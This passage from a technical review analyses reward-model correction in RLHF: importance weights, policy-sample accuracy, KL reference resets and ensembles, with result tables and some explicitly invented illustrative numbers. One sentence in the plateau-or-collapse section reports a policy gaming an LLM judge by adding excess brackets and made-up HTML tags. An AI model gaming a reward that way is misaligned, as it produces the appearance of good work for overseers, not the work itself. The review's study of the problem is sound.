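where x is a prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses that π generates independently, and 1{…} equals one if the condition inside holds and zero otherwise. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, use this formula for pairs from any source.

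The 2025 paper by Ackermann and colleagues uses a slightly different version, which checks whether the two models agree on whether y₁ scores higher than y₂. The versions differ only on ties. A reward model that gave every response the same score would get about 0 percent under the first and about 50 percent under the second. Both versions count two identical responses as an agreement, which is a bigger problem in practice because a policy that has narrowed its output will more often write the same short summary twice. Accuracy would then rise even if the reward model were no better, so identical pairs should be left out.

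The measurement takes five steps:

1. Save the policy and choose prompts that no reward model has trained on.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt at the temperature used in reinforcement learning, which was 0.7 in the 2025 experiments.
3. Drop identical pairs, score the rest with the gold model and mark the higher-scoring response as the winner.
4. Score the same pairs with every reward model under comparison.
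5. Compute each model's accuracy, the difference between models and an interval for both.

An accuracy of p measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 2026 follow-up by Ackermann and colleagues used 4,096 pairs to measure the Bradley–Terry loss, and the same number works well for accuracy. If a reward model ranks 65 percent of those pairs correctly, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 4,096) = 0.0075, and the 95 percent interval runs from 63.5 to 66.5 percent.

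Comparing two reward models on the same pairs is more precise than using a separate sample for each, because pairs that both models rank the same way don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the models disagree on 410 of the 4,096 pairs, and the corrected model is right on 246 of those and the other model on 164. The difference is 82 pairs, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of about √410 / 4,096, or 0.5 points. With separate samples of the same size, the standard error would be about 1.05 points, and a difference of 2.0 points could be chance.

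These intervals only cover the choice of prompts and responses. Two reward models with the same data and different random seeds also disagree on some pairs, and with weights this close to one, the seed may matter more than the weights. A convincing comparison would therefore retrain several reward models with the weights and several without them. (If there are several pairs per prompt, the interval should come from resampling whole prompts, because pairs that share a prompt aren't independent.)

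### Why held-out accuracy is not a substitute

Developers usually already have the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its original dataset, which takes less work to measure than accuracy on policy samples. Razin and colleagues show how misleading this accuracy can be. They trained five reward models for a policy based on Pythia 2.8B, using a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold model. They varied the proportion of training pairs that came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset.

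| Share of training prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model with the best accuracy on UltraFeedback had the worst accuracy on the policy's responses. Matching the training data to the policy raised accuracy by 7.3 points, and replacing only half of the pairs raised it by 5.3. These gains give a rough idea of what a successful correction might achieve, but they came from new pairs with new labels, which contain information that reweighting old pairs cannot supply. The mismatch between UltraFeedback and the policy may also be larger than the one between an SFT policy and the same policy after reinforcement learning.

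Shifts between datasets cause similar problems. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained a large reward model on preference labels from a smaller one, then tested both models on the original dataset and on others. In one case, the large model scored 0.33 points higher than the small one on the original dataset, but 2.61 points lower on another dataset about helpfulness.

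### The two-dimensional experiment

The direct evidence that importance weights restore policy-sample accuracy comes from a toy problem in the 2025 paper. In place of a language model, Ackermann and colleagues used a policy that picks a point (a, b) in a square, where both coordinates lie between −1.5 and 1.5. There is only one prompt, and the true reward, which plays the part of the gold model, is

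r(a, b) = |√(a² + b²) − 0.7| + sin(4πa) + sin(6πb)

This is a variant of the Rastrigin function, a standard test for optimization methods because it has many local peaks. Here the sine terms go through six waves along one axis and nine along the other, which produces dozens of peaks. The proxy reward model is a neural network with four hidden units and only 17 parameters, so it can't represent this surface. At best it captures the general slope in the region where most of its training pairs lie.

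The initial policy is a normal distribution around the centre of the square. Ackermann and colleagues trained it with PPO and retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples, using importance weights without flattening them. The first reward model quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. The corrected reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and training could continue. After three rounds the policy was close to optimal, while standard PPO stagnated.

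This demonstrates the mechanism, but almost everything about the problem favours correction. The reward model fits very badly, which is when weights can help. The initial policy also covers the whole square. Its variance is 0.7 in each direction, so its density in the corners is still about 1/25 of its density at the centre, and there are labelled pairs near wherever the policy moves.

The raw weights also stay usable because there are only two dimensions. Suppose the policy has narrowed to a standard deviation of 0.3 around a point 0.7 from the centre. The effective sample size is then about 2.7 percent of the labelled pairs, so 10,000 pairs carry as much information as 270 equally weighted ones. That can still train a network with 17 parameters. For language models, the spread of weights assumed earlier left an effective sample size of only about two pairs.

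The reward model was trained for 50 passes over the data, but it is far too small to fit every training example, so the importance weights should still have influenced the trained model.

For language models, the July 2025 paper reports gold win rates, average gold scores and some win rates judged by GPT-4.1 nano, but not the reward model's accuracy on policy samples. So for language models, its conclusion that correction makes the reward model more accurate is based on the theory and on the better final policies.

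### Accuracy can improve because the policy moved

Even if measured accuracy rose during a corrected run, the reward model might not be the reason, because accuracy also depends on the policy.

In their 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B against a fixed, unweighted reward model, moving the KL reference at regular intervals. During training, they tracked the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own responses.

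Within each stage, the proxy reward first rose quickly and the gradient (the direction and size of the policy's updates) grew large. Once the proxy reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the Bradley–Terry loss fell with it. The reward model was fixed, so its predictions of the gold model's choices improved only because the policy was now writing different responses.

Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that a small gradient tends to lead the policy to a flat maximum, where slightly different responses get similar proxy scores. They assume that the true reward changes smoothly, so that two similar responses can't differ much in quality. If the proxy gives such a pair very different scores, it must be making a mistake. Let P be the share of pairs that lie within a distance δ of each other but have proxy scores more than K apart, and let L be the fastest rate at which the true reward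 can change with distance. For K greater than Lδ, they prove that

excess loss ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

where the excess loss is how far the proxy's loss exceeds that of the true reward. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10 percent, the right-hand side is 0.013. Reducing the number of such pairs lowers this floor, but it doesn't guarantee that the loss itself will fall. The argument also assumes a continuous space of responses, and Ackermann and colleagues note that distance is hard to define for text. They add that a flat maximum can still be a wrong one.

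The stronger evidence comes from an experiment with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, in which Ackermann and colleagues penalized the size of the gradient, a technique called gradient regularization. A stronger penalty gave a lower Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses, and a strong enough penalty brought the loss below its value at the start of training. This means the reward model predicted the gold model's choices better on the trained policy's responses than on those of the policy that had supplied its training data. The researchers didn't see this with a KL penalty or with reference resets.

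A change in the difficulty of the pairs can have the same effect. Suppose a reward model ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly when the gold scores are far apart and 55 percent when they are close. If one pair in five has a wide gap, its overall accuracy is 62 percent. If the policy changes so that half of the pairs have a wide gap, accuracy rises to 72.5 percent with the same reward model. Reporting accuracy separately for wide and narrow gaps would reveal this.

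### A two-by-two test

Testing both reward models on samples from both the SFT policy and the current policy separates the two causes. The current policy is the one whose probabilities were used to compute the weights. The table shows invented numbers for a correction that works.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the SFT policy's responses | Accuracy on the current policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without weights | 75.0% | 66.0% |
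| Retrained with weights | 74.0% | 68.5% |
| Difference | −1.0 | +2.5 |

Differences within a row come from the policy, and differences within a column come from the reward model. If the correction works, accuracy should rise in the right-hand column and stay the same or fall slightly in the left-hand one, because a model of limited size loses some fit on the old responses as it fits the new ones better. The advantage of weighting is 3.5 points larger on the current policy's responses than on the SFT policy's. If each difference has a standard error of 0.5 points, as in the earlier example, the standard error of this contrast is about 0.7 points, so 4,096 pairs per policy would be more than enough to detect it.

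A similar gain in both columns would mean that the weighted model is just a better reward model in general, perhaps because of a lucky seed. Nearly identical rows would mean that the weights had no measurable effect. This second result seems the most likely for the 2025 experiments, because their weights were so close to one.

The baseline should be a reward model retrained without weighting, because using the original reward model would probably overstate the effect of the correction. The current policy was trained against the original model and has learned to produce responses that this model overrates. A second reward model with somewhat different errors would tend to look more accurate on those responses even without weighted training data. The unweighted retrained model has the same advantage as the corrected one, so comparing the two removes this bias. For the same reason, the test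 should come before either retrained model is used to train a policy.

Measuring accuracy on 4,096 pairs requires 8,192 responses from each policy, only about 8 percent of what it generates in one stage of PPO.

### Whether higher accuracy brings higher gold reward

A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. Razin and colleagues explain one reason. The further a response's score is above the average for its prompt, the more reinforcement learning raises its probability. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives all the likely ones nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

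They measure this with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, so even a perfectly accurate one can have arbitrarily low variance.

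Razin and colleagues tested this by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. They rescaled all the reward models to a common range and used each to train the Pythia 2.8B policy. The compressed model was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the less accurate models. It raised gold reward much more slowly than they did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a proxy raised gold reward more than training on the gold model.

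After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation shouldn't be generalized, because Razin and colleagues built the compressed model to be accurate and slow. Among the five reward models they trained on preference pairs, accuracy on the policy's responses and variance rose together, so we can't tell from those five which one mattered. Accuracy also becomes more important in longer runs, where gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell.

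A corrected reward model could therefore increase gold reward by spreading its scores more widely, without being more accurate. Anyone running the two-by-two test can check for this without collecting new responses, by putting both models' rewards on a common scale and comparing their variance on the same responses.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a gap between accuracy and usefulness in a different kind of reward model, a language model that reads two stories and names the better one. Some of these judges answer directly, while others write out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with a larger gold judge more often than the direct ones did at every size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with online direct preference optimization, which updates a policy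 directly on freshly sampled pairs that a judge has ranked.

In seven of eight matched settings, training with the less accurate direct judges produced the better policy, as rated by the gold judge. The average advantage at the policies' peaks was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Similarly, training with an earlier saved version of one reasoning judge, which had 79.2 percent accuracy, produced a better policy than training with a later version that had 82.3 percent.

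These accuracies come from a fixed set of human-written stories, so they are evidence against relying on held-out accuracy, not against relying on policy-sample accuracy. The direct judges may well have been more accurate on the stories that the policies wrote. Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with direct judges, which would fit the reasoning judges losing accuracy faster. But the gold judge also answers directly and belongs to the same model family, so it may share the direct judges' preferences. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the direct judges' policies in 42, which is too even a split to show which policies were better.

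They also point out that average accuracy doesn't show which pairs a reward model gets wrong. Reversing a label may change the policy's update a lot or very little, depending on the pair. Two reward models with the same accuracy on policy samples can therefore push a policy in different directions.

Accuracy and outcomes sometimes improve together. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept updating a reward model on the policy's own responses, using the reward model's scores to sort them into good and bad. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3 percent, and a policy trained with the improved model won 33.9 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, up from 30.2 percent. However, the six accuracy benchmarks also use fixed responses.

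The closest evidence on policy samples comes from the 2026 follow-up by Ackermann and colleagues. They compared the Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's responses with gold reward in runs with and without reference resets. At the same loss, the runs with resets reached higher gold reward.

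## Comparing gold reward under PPO and GRPO

For language models, the main evidence that correction helps is the gold reward of the final policies. Ackermann and colleagues trained most of these policies with PPO, which uses a value network, and the largest with GRPO, which instead compares multiple responses to the same prompt with each other.

### Final win rates

The table gives gold win rates in percent. Standard training means GRPO for Pythia 6.9B and PPO for the other policies. DPO and WPO train the policy without a separate reward model.

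| Task and policy | SFT policy | DPO | WPO | Standard training | Corrected, m = 2 | Corrected, m = 3 | Gain at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 17.8 ± 4.5 | 43.7 ± 0.7 | 47.0 ± 2.2 | 62.9 ± 2.7 | 71.4 ± 2.9 | 73.6 ± 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 9.1 |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 | 28.1 |
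| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 14.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 | 3.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 3.4 |

The corrected method beat standard training in all six settings, with both two and three stages. On summarization, the two-stage version beat it using a third fewer policy samples, so a longer run can't explain the better result.

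Only the first row has repeated runs, and its ± figures are standard deviations over three random seeds. The gain of 10.7 points has a standard error of about 1.8 points. With so few runs, that gives a 95 percent interval of very roughly 5 to 16 points, so the gain is real but its size is uncertain. The gap between the methods seems steadier than the win rates. In two single-seed experiments with the same model, PPO's win rate differed by almost 5 points, but the two-stage version led it by 9.0 and 10.0 points, close to the average of 8.5 here.

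The other five settings have one run each. If single runs vary as much there as they do for Pythia 1B on summarization, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The summarization gains are all well above that. The two chatbot gains are about that size, so either could be luck, and they are weak evidence on their own. Pythia 1B also did slightly better on AlpacaFarm with two stages than with three, which could be noise or could mean that the second correction added nothing.

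Percentage points can also understate a gain near the top of the scale. Qwen's 9.1-point gain on summarization nearly halved the share of posts on which it failed to beat the reference summary, from 19.5 to 10.4 percent.

The Pythia 6.9B runs can't show whether correction works better with GRPO than with PPO, because they also used a larger policy, a reward model much smaller than the policy, and a different KL penalty. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so the β of 0.1 in these runs is not comparable with PPO's 0.05. GRPO has no value network, so resetting one cannot account for the gain of 14.9 points in these runs.

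### A weak baseline for Pythia 2.8B

The largest gain in the table, 28.1 points, is due in large part to a poor baseline. PPO took Pythia 2.8B to only 47.3 percent, 15.6 points below the much smaller Pythia 1B and 17.5 points below DPO with the same policy. Huang and colleagues, using much the same PPO code, found that larger models gained more in response quality, so something probably went wrong in the Pythia 2.8B run. Ackermann and colleagues used the same β for both Pythia sizes without tuning it for the larger one, and they ran only one seed, so a bad setting or an unlucky seed could be responsible.

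The corrected run seems to have had the same trouble at first. It reached 63.4 percent with two stages, still below DPO, and the third stage added 12.0 points. In the other five settings the third stage added at most 2.2 points, so the 12.0-point gain looks more like recovery from a bad start than the effect of one more correction.

The 2026 follow-up by Ackermann and colleagues provides a better baseline. They trained three of the same models on the same summarization task with GRPO and a fixed KL reference and tuned β for both Pythia models.

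| Policy | Standard PPO, 2025 | Standard GRPO, 2026 | Corrected PPO, m = 3 | Gain over PPO | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 68.5 | 75.4 | 28.1 | 6.9 |

This comparison is rough because the baseline and the corrected runs now use different algorithms. However, the GRPO runs did not start from stronger policies, since the SFT policies for Qwen and Pythia 2.8B had win rates 3.5 and 2.5 points lower than in 2025. Against the tuned baseline, the gain for Pythia 2.8B falls from 28.1 points to 6.9, while the gains for the other two models change little. A gain of 7 to 11 points is therefore a better estimate for these three models than the range in the main table.

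### DPO and WPO as reference points

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves and never generates new responses. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(winner) / π_SFT(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π_SFT(loser)])

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a scaled log-ratio of the policy's probabilities in place of the reward model's score. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) multiplies each pair's loss by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this weight leaves out the division by the SFT policy's probabilities that an importance weight requires. The weight would be correct, up to a constant factor, only if the SFT policy gave every response the same probability.

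WPO also gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. It has a higher win rate than DPO in three settings and a lower one in the other three, including both chatbot settings, although Ackermann and colleagues describe its improvement over DPO as consistent. Its clearest gain, 3.3 points, is in the setting with repeated seeds.

On summarization, Ackermann and colleagues report results for DPO and WPO after only 100,000 samples because longer training lowered the gold score, possibly by overfitting the policies to the training prompts. They also tried four values of β for these two methods but used a default value for PPO on Pythia. The table therefore compares tuned DPO policies, stopped before they deteriorated, with untuned PPO policies at the end of training. This may partly explain why standard training lost to DPO in three of the six settings.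 The three-stage corrected method beat DPO in all six, although by only 1.9 points with Qwen on AlpacaFarm.

### How to read an overoptimization curve

A final win rate measures a policy at only one point in training and doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. For one Reddit post about an expensive birthday present, the gold model scored the reference summary at −4.88, the PPO policy's summary at −8.63 and the corrected policy's summary at −5.41. Both policies' summaries score below the reference, so the corrected policy's 3.2-point improvement doesn't change the win rate. An overoptimization curve avoids both problems by plotting the average gold score throughout training.

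The horizontal axis can be either the number of policy samples or the KL divergence from the SFT policy, and the choice can change which method seems better. These invented numbers describe two training runs:

| Policy samples | Run A: KL divergence | Run A: gold score | Run B: KL divergence | Run B: gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 nats | −8.0 | 10 nats | −8.6 |
| 200,000 | 40 nats | −7.5 | 20 nats | −8.0 |
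| 300,000 | 60 nats | −8.5 | 40 nats | −7.5 |

Run A leads by 0.5 points after 200,000 samples, but run B leads by 1.0 after 300,000. The runs score the same at equal KL divergence (−8.0 at 20 nats and −7.5 at 40), and their peaks are the same. Run B moves along the same curve more slowly and has not yet reached the decline. Someone who saw only the final scores would conclude that run B had the better reward model, but stopping run A earlier would have given the same result.

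Comparing the methods at equal samples is still useful to a developer with a fixed budget. Comparing them at equal KL divergence is more informative for judging a corrected reward model, because moving the KL reference lets the policy go further from the SFT policy, and that alone may raise its score. Comparing peaks shows the best result each method could have produced with perfect early stopping, but finding the peak requires the gold model. A developer who has only the proxy can't tell when to stop, and might reasonably prefer a method with a slightly lower peak and no decline after it.

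The proxy reward belongs on the same plot, because a stalled gold reward suggests overoptimization only if the proxy reward is still rising. If both have levelled off, the policy may just have learned as much as it can with this reward model and KL penalty.

### The 2025 training curves

For Pythia 1B on summarization, Ackermann and colleagues plot the average gold score against the number of policy samples (up to 300,000) and against KL divergence (up to about 60 nats). The corrected runs match standard PPO until the first retraining at 100,000 samples. After that, their gold score rises while standard PPO's stops improving.

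The two methods match over the shared first stage, which confirms that they had equally good starts. The whole gain therefore comes from changes made at 100,000 samples or later, but the timing alone doesn't show how much comes from the weights and how much from the resets.

The 95 percent confidence intervals in both plots are much less certain than their label suggests. Ackermann and colleagues bootstrapped them by repeatedly drawing runs at random, with replacement, and recalculating the average. For the KL plot, they first interpolated each run's scores to a common grid of KL values. With three runs, one draw in 27, or 3.7 percent, consists of the lowest run three times, and the same share consists of the highest. A 95 percent interval normally cuts off only 2.5 percent at each end, so it stretches from the lowest run to the highest. The range of three independent runs has only a 75 percent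 chance of containing the true median.

The corrected method also does better on the other two measures. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the strength of PPO's KL penalty in a single-seed experiment, no setting matched the corrected run on either the trade-off between gold score and KL divergence or the best score reached. So the corrected policy did not get its higher score just by moving further from the SFT policy.

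### Plateau or collapse

A method can improve on standard training by raising the level at which the gold reward stalls or by preventing the gold reward from collapsing. In the 2025 experiments on language models, correction raised the plateau. Standard PPO stopped improving, but it ended with a gold win rate of 62.9 percent, far above the SFT policy's 17.8 percent. Among the baselines in the main comparison, only DPO and WPO had gold scores that clearly fell with longer training, and neither has a separate reward model to correct. The two-dimensional toy problem is the only experiment in the 2025 paper in which the true reward fell under standard PPO but kept rising with correction.

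By contrast, the 2026 follow-up reports a real collapse in accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with another language model judging the answers. Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent after it. In the same experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's score rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early, and the policy learned to get undeserved high scores by adding excess brackets and made-up HTML tags.

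With a KL penalty, the larger policy finished at 55.5 percent. Standard PPO in the 2025 paper also had a KL penalty, which may be why it never collapsed. So those experiments did not test whether a corrected reward model could prevent a collapse when the penalty is weak or absent.

The PPO plateau may not have been overoptimization. The 2025 paper plots the proxy reward for the toy problem but not for the language models, so readers can't tell whether the proxy kept rising after the gold score stalled. Ackermann and colleagues also recommend making each stage long enough for the policy to converge on the current reward model. If PPO had nearly converged by 100,000 samples, its gold score would have stalled even without overoptimization, and moving the KL reference would have let the policy improve again even with the old reward model.

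The follow-up plots both proxy and gold reward for two GRPO runs in which the reward model was not retrained. One run had β = 0.06 and a fixed KL reference. The other had β = 0.3 and moved the reference every 200 steps. In theory, the two should reach about the same proxy reward after five of these resets. At 1,200 steps their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. Gold reward can therefore plateau at a higher level without any correction to the reward model.

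## Separating the reweighting from the other changes

Gold reward can rise after a reference reset even when the reward model stays the same, so any estimate of the weights' effect must first subtract the effect of the resets. Ackermann and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that tests parts of a method separately, on summarization with Pythia 1B and a single random seed.

| Run | Gold win rate | Average gold score | Gain in win rate over PPO | Share of the full gain |
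|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 | – | – |
| Value network and optimizer reset | 60.0% | −8.41 | 0.4 | 3% |
| New KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 | 7.9 | 65% |
| Full method, m = 2 | 68.6% | −7.56 | 9.0 | 74% |
| Full method, m = 3 | 71.7% | −7.28 | 12.1 | 100% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the first reward model produces about two thirds of the three-stage gain in win rate. The share is nearly the same for the average gold score, at 0.91 of 1.34 points. The remaining 4.2 points of win rate come from retraining, the importance weights, and the value and optimizer resets combined. The weights can account for all 4.2 points only if retraining and the resets contributed nothing.

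Even 4.2 points may overstate what the method adds beyond moving the reference. Ackermann and colleagues describe the new-reference run as continued training with the first reward model, but they don't say how many times they moved the reference. If they moved it once, the matching run is the full method with m = 2, and everything else in the method adds only 1.1 points. The third stage's further 3.1 points could then come largely from moving the reference a second time.

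Both figures are small compared with the noise. The exponent sweep gives a better estimate of that noise than the standard deviations from the main experiments, where each seed had its own SFT policy and labelled pairs, which the runs in an ablation can share. If the exponent made no difference, as the flat response suggests, the spread of the sweep's four win rates is run-to-run noise, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The difference between two such runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. The new reference's 7.9 points are 2.7 times that, so the effect is probably real. The remaining 4.2 points are about 1.5 times that, and 1.1 points would be well within the noise.

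The effect of the value and optimizer resets is also hard to estimate, because it may depend on the reference. Moving the reference suddenly removes most of the KL penalty from PPO's reward, which makes the value network's predictions wrong. A new value network might then help by more than the 0.4 points in the table, or it might hurt, because its first predictions are also bad.

### Why a weaker KL penalty is not enough

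Moving the reference weakens the KL penalty, so the corrected run may have done better only because standard PPO's penalty was too strong. Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training standard PPO with β at 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001. These values span 0.017, the single-stage equivalent of three stages at 0.05. Tuning helped standard PPO, but no value matched the three-stage corrected run, whose β was untuned.

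This rules out one explanation of the gain, that the full method is just PPO with a looser penalty. But it isn't evidence that the weights help, because none of the PPO runs in the sweep moved the reference. In the 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues found the same pattern with a reward model they never retrained. For Pythia 1B, no penalty strength with a fixed reference did as well as resetting the reference. The 2025 sweep would therefore probably have come out the same way even if the weights had no effect.

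Another schedule kept the SFT policy as the reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in stage i. If every stage converges, this schedule has the same optimum at the end of each stage as resetting the reference. It did better than a constant penalty but worse than resetting the reference.

Their explanation is that a reset keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous stage. A weak penalty with a fixed reference doesn't, because it measures distance from the SFT policy rather than from where the policy is now. A policy that has learned to write good summaries can then drift towards an error in the reward model with little added penalty.

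One of their results fits poorly with their broader theory that resets help by leading the policy to flat maxima. Gradient regularization aims at flat maxima directly, but on the same model and task its best single-seed run reached a gold win rate of 58.4 percent, compared with 78.1 percent for resets. They don't state how long those runs were, so the comparison is rough, but flatness alone may not explain the effect of resets.

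### Reference resets with an unweighted reward model

The new-reference run in the 2025 ablation uses the same procedure as reference resets. ProRL, a method for training models to reason, introduced that name at about the same time and used resets to stop the KL penalty from outgrowing the reward. The follow-up applied resets to summarization, using GRPO and a single unweighted reward model. The table shows its results beside those of the corrected runs.

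| Policy | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with reference resets | Change | Corrected PPO, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 | 75.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 | Not run |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 | 89.6% |

With no change to the reward model, resets alone beat the corrected method by 4.5 points for Pythia 1B and at least match it for Pythia 2.8B. However, resets did not improve Qwen 1.5B under GRPO, and the corrected run finished 7.6 points higher than the run with resets.

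Several differences between the two sets of experiments prevent a clean comparison:

- **Algorithm.** The corrected runs used PPO, and the follow-up used GRPO with eight responses to each prompt.
- **Tuning.** The corrected Pythia runs used a default β, while the follow-up tried five values for Pythia 1B with resets and four for Pythia 2.8B. If the researchers picked the value with the highest gold win rate, luck alone could add about 2 points to the best of five.
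- **Length.** The corrected runs generated 300,000 responses. The follow-up's experiment on the spacing of resets ran for 1,500 steps with a batch size of 256. That comes to 384,000 responses if the batch size counts responses, and about 3.1 million if it counts prompts.
- **Number of resets.** A corrected run with m = 3 moved the reference twice. The follow-up normally moved it every 200 steps, which makes seven times in 1,500 steps.
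- **Repeats.** The follow-up reports one win rate per setting with no measure of spread.

Most of these differences favour the follow-up. The Pythia results show that a run can reach this level of gold reward on this task without importance weights, but they don't show that resets are better than correction or that correction adds nothing to resets.

The Qwen result is the best evidence in either paper that the full method does something resets can't, but it has two weaknesses. The follow-up lists a search over β on summarization for the two Pythia models but none for Qwen, so the Qwen run with resets may have used a poor β. It is also unclear whether resets would have failed under PPO, because the 2025 ablation covered only Pythia 1B. Training Qwen 1.5B with PPO, a moving reference and the original reward model would show whether the corrected run's 9.1-point gain remains.

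Resets also had little effect on a chatbot task in the follow-up, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results. Over three runs on AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B averaged a win rate of 30.6 percent with resets and 30.4 percent with a fixed reference. The corrected method's gains on AlpacaFarm were also small, at 3.2 and 3.4 points. Except for Qwen 1.5B on summarization, the full method and resets alone made large gains in the same settings, as one would expect if resets caused most of the full method's improvement.

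Moving the reference in DPO changed the win rate by less than 2 points for all four policies. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO has no reward model, so there are no reward model errors that resets could help the policy avoid.

### What repeated resets optimize

The result that stages add up their rewards follows from a short calculation. In stage i, the policy π maximizes

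E[Rᵢ(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ πᵢ₋₁)

where Rᵢ is the current reward model and πᵢ₋₁ is the policy at the end of the previous stage. Define a target policy

π*(y | x) = πᵢ₋₁(y | x) × exp(Rᵢ(x, y) / β) / Zᵢ(x)

where Zᵢ(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Solving this for Rᵢ and substituting it into the objective gives, for each prompt,

β log Zᵢ(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π = π*, so the target is the best policy for the stage. If every stage reaches its target, each one multiplies the previous policy by another exponential, and after m stages

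π_m(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × exp([R₁(x, y) + … + R_m(x, y)] / β)

This is the policy that a single stage would produce with the average of the m reward models and a penalty of β/m.

For the corrected method, the sum includes R₁, the original, uncorrected reward model. R₁ makes up half of the total at m = 2 and a third at m = 3. So even with perfect importance weights, the policy would be optimal for a mixture of corrected and uncorrected models rather than for the corrected model alone.

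Retraining the reward model could matter a lot, but it helps only as far as the new models make different mistakes. Suppose β = 1 and the SFT policy writes a good summary 100 times as often as a bad one, but the first reward model scores the bad one 2 points higher. Three stages with that model multiply the bad summary's odds by exp(6), or about 403, so the policy writes it 80 percent of the time when counting only these two summaries. If the second reward model instead scores the bad summary 1 point lower than the good one and the third scores them equally, the exponents sum to 1 and the bad summary's share is under 3 percent. If the second and third models are near-copies of the first and score the bad summary 1.9 points higher, its share is still 77 percent.

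Summing the scores this way does not require aligning the reward models' offsets first, because Z absorbs any constant that a model adds to its scores for all responses to a prompt. Differences in scale still matter, so a retrained model that spreads its scores twice as widely has twice the influence.

The calculated average also assumes that each stage converges, which requires the policy to keep sampling the alternatives. If the policy has almost stopped writing good summaries, a better reward model in the next stage has almost none to reward, so the first reward model's mistakes may last longer than the formula implies. The formula also predicts that, for a fixed reward model, resets do no better than a weaker penalty, but the experiments contradict this.

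### Retrained reward models as an ensemble

Averaging reward models is an older defence against overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same pairs, labelled by a gold model. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. The researchers then used PPO to train a policy against the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

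An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. With 25 percent of the labels deliberately wrong, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalizing disagreement among its members both prevented overoptimization at β = 0.01. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to prevent it, which clearly lowered the gold reward.

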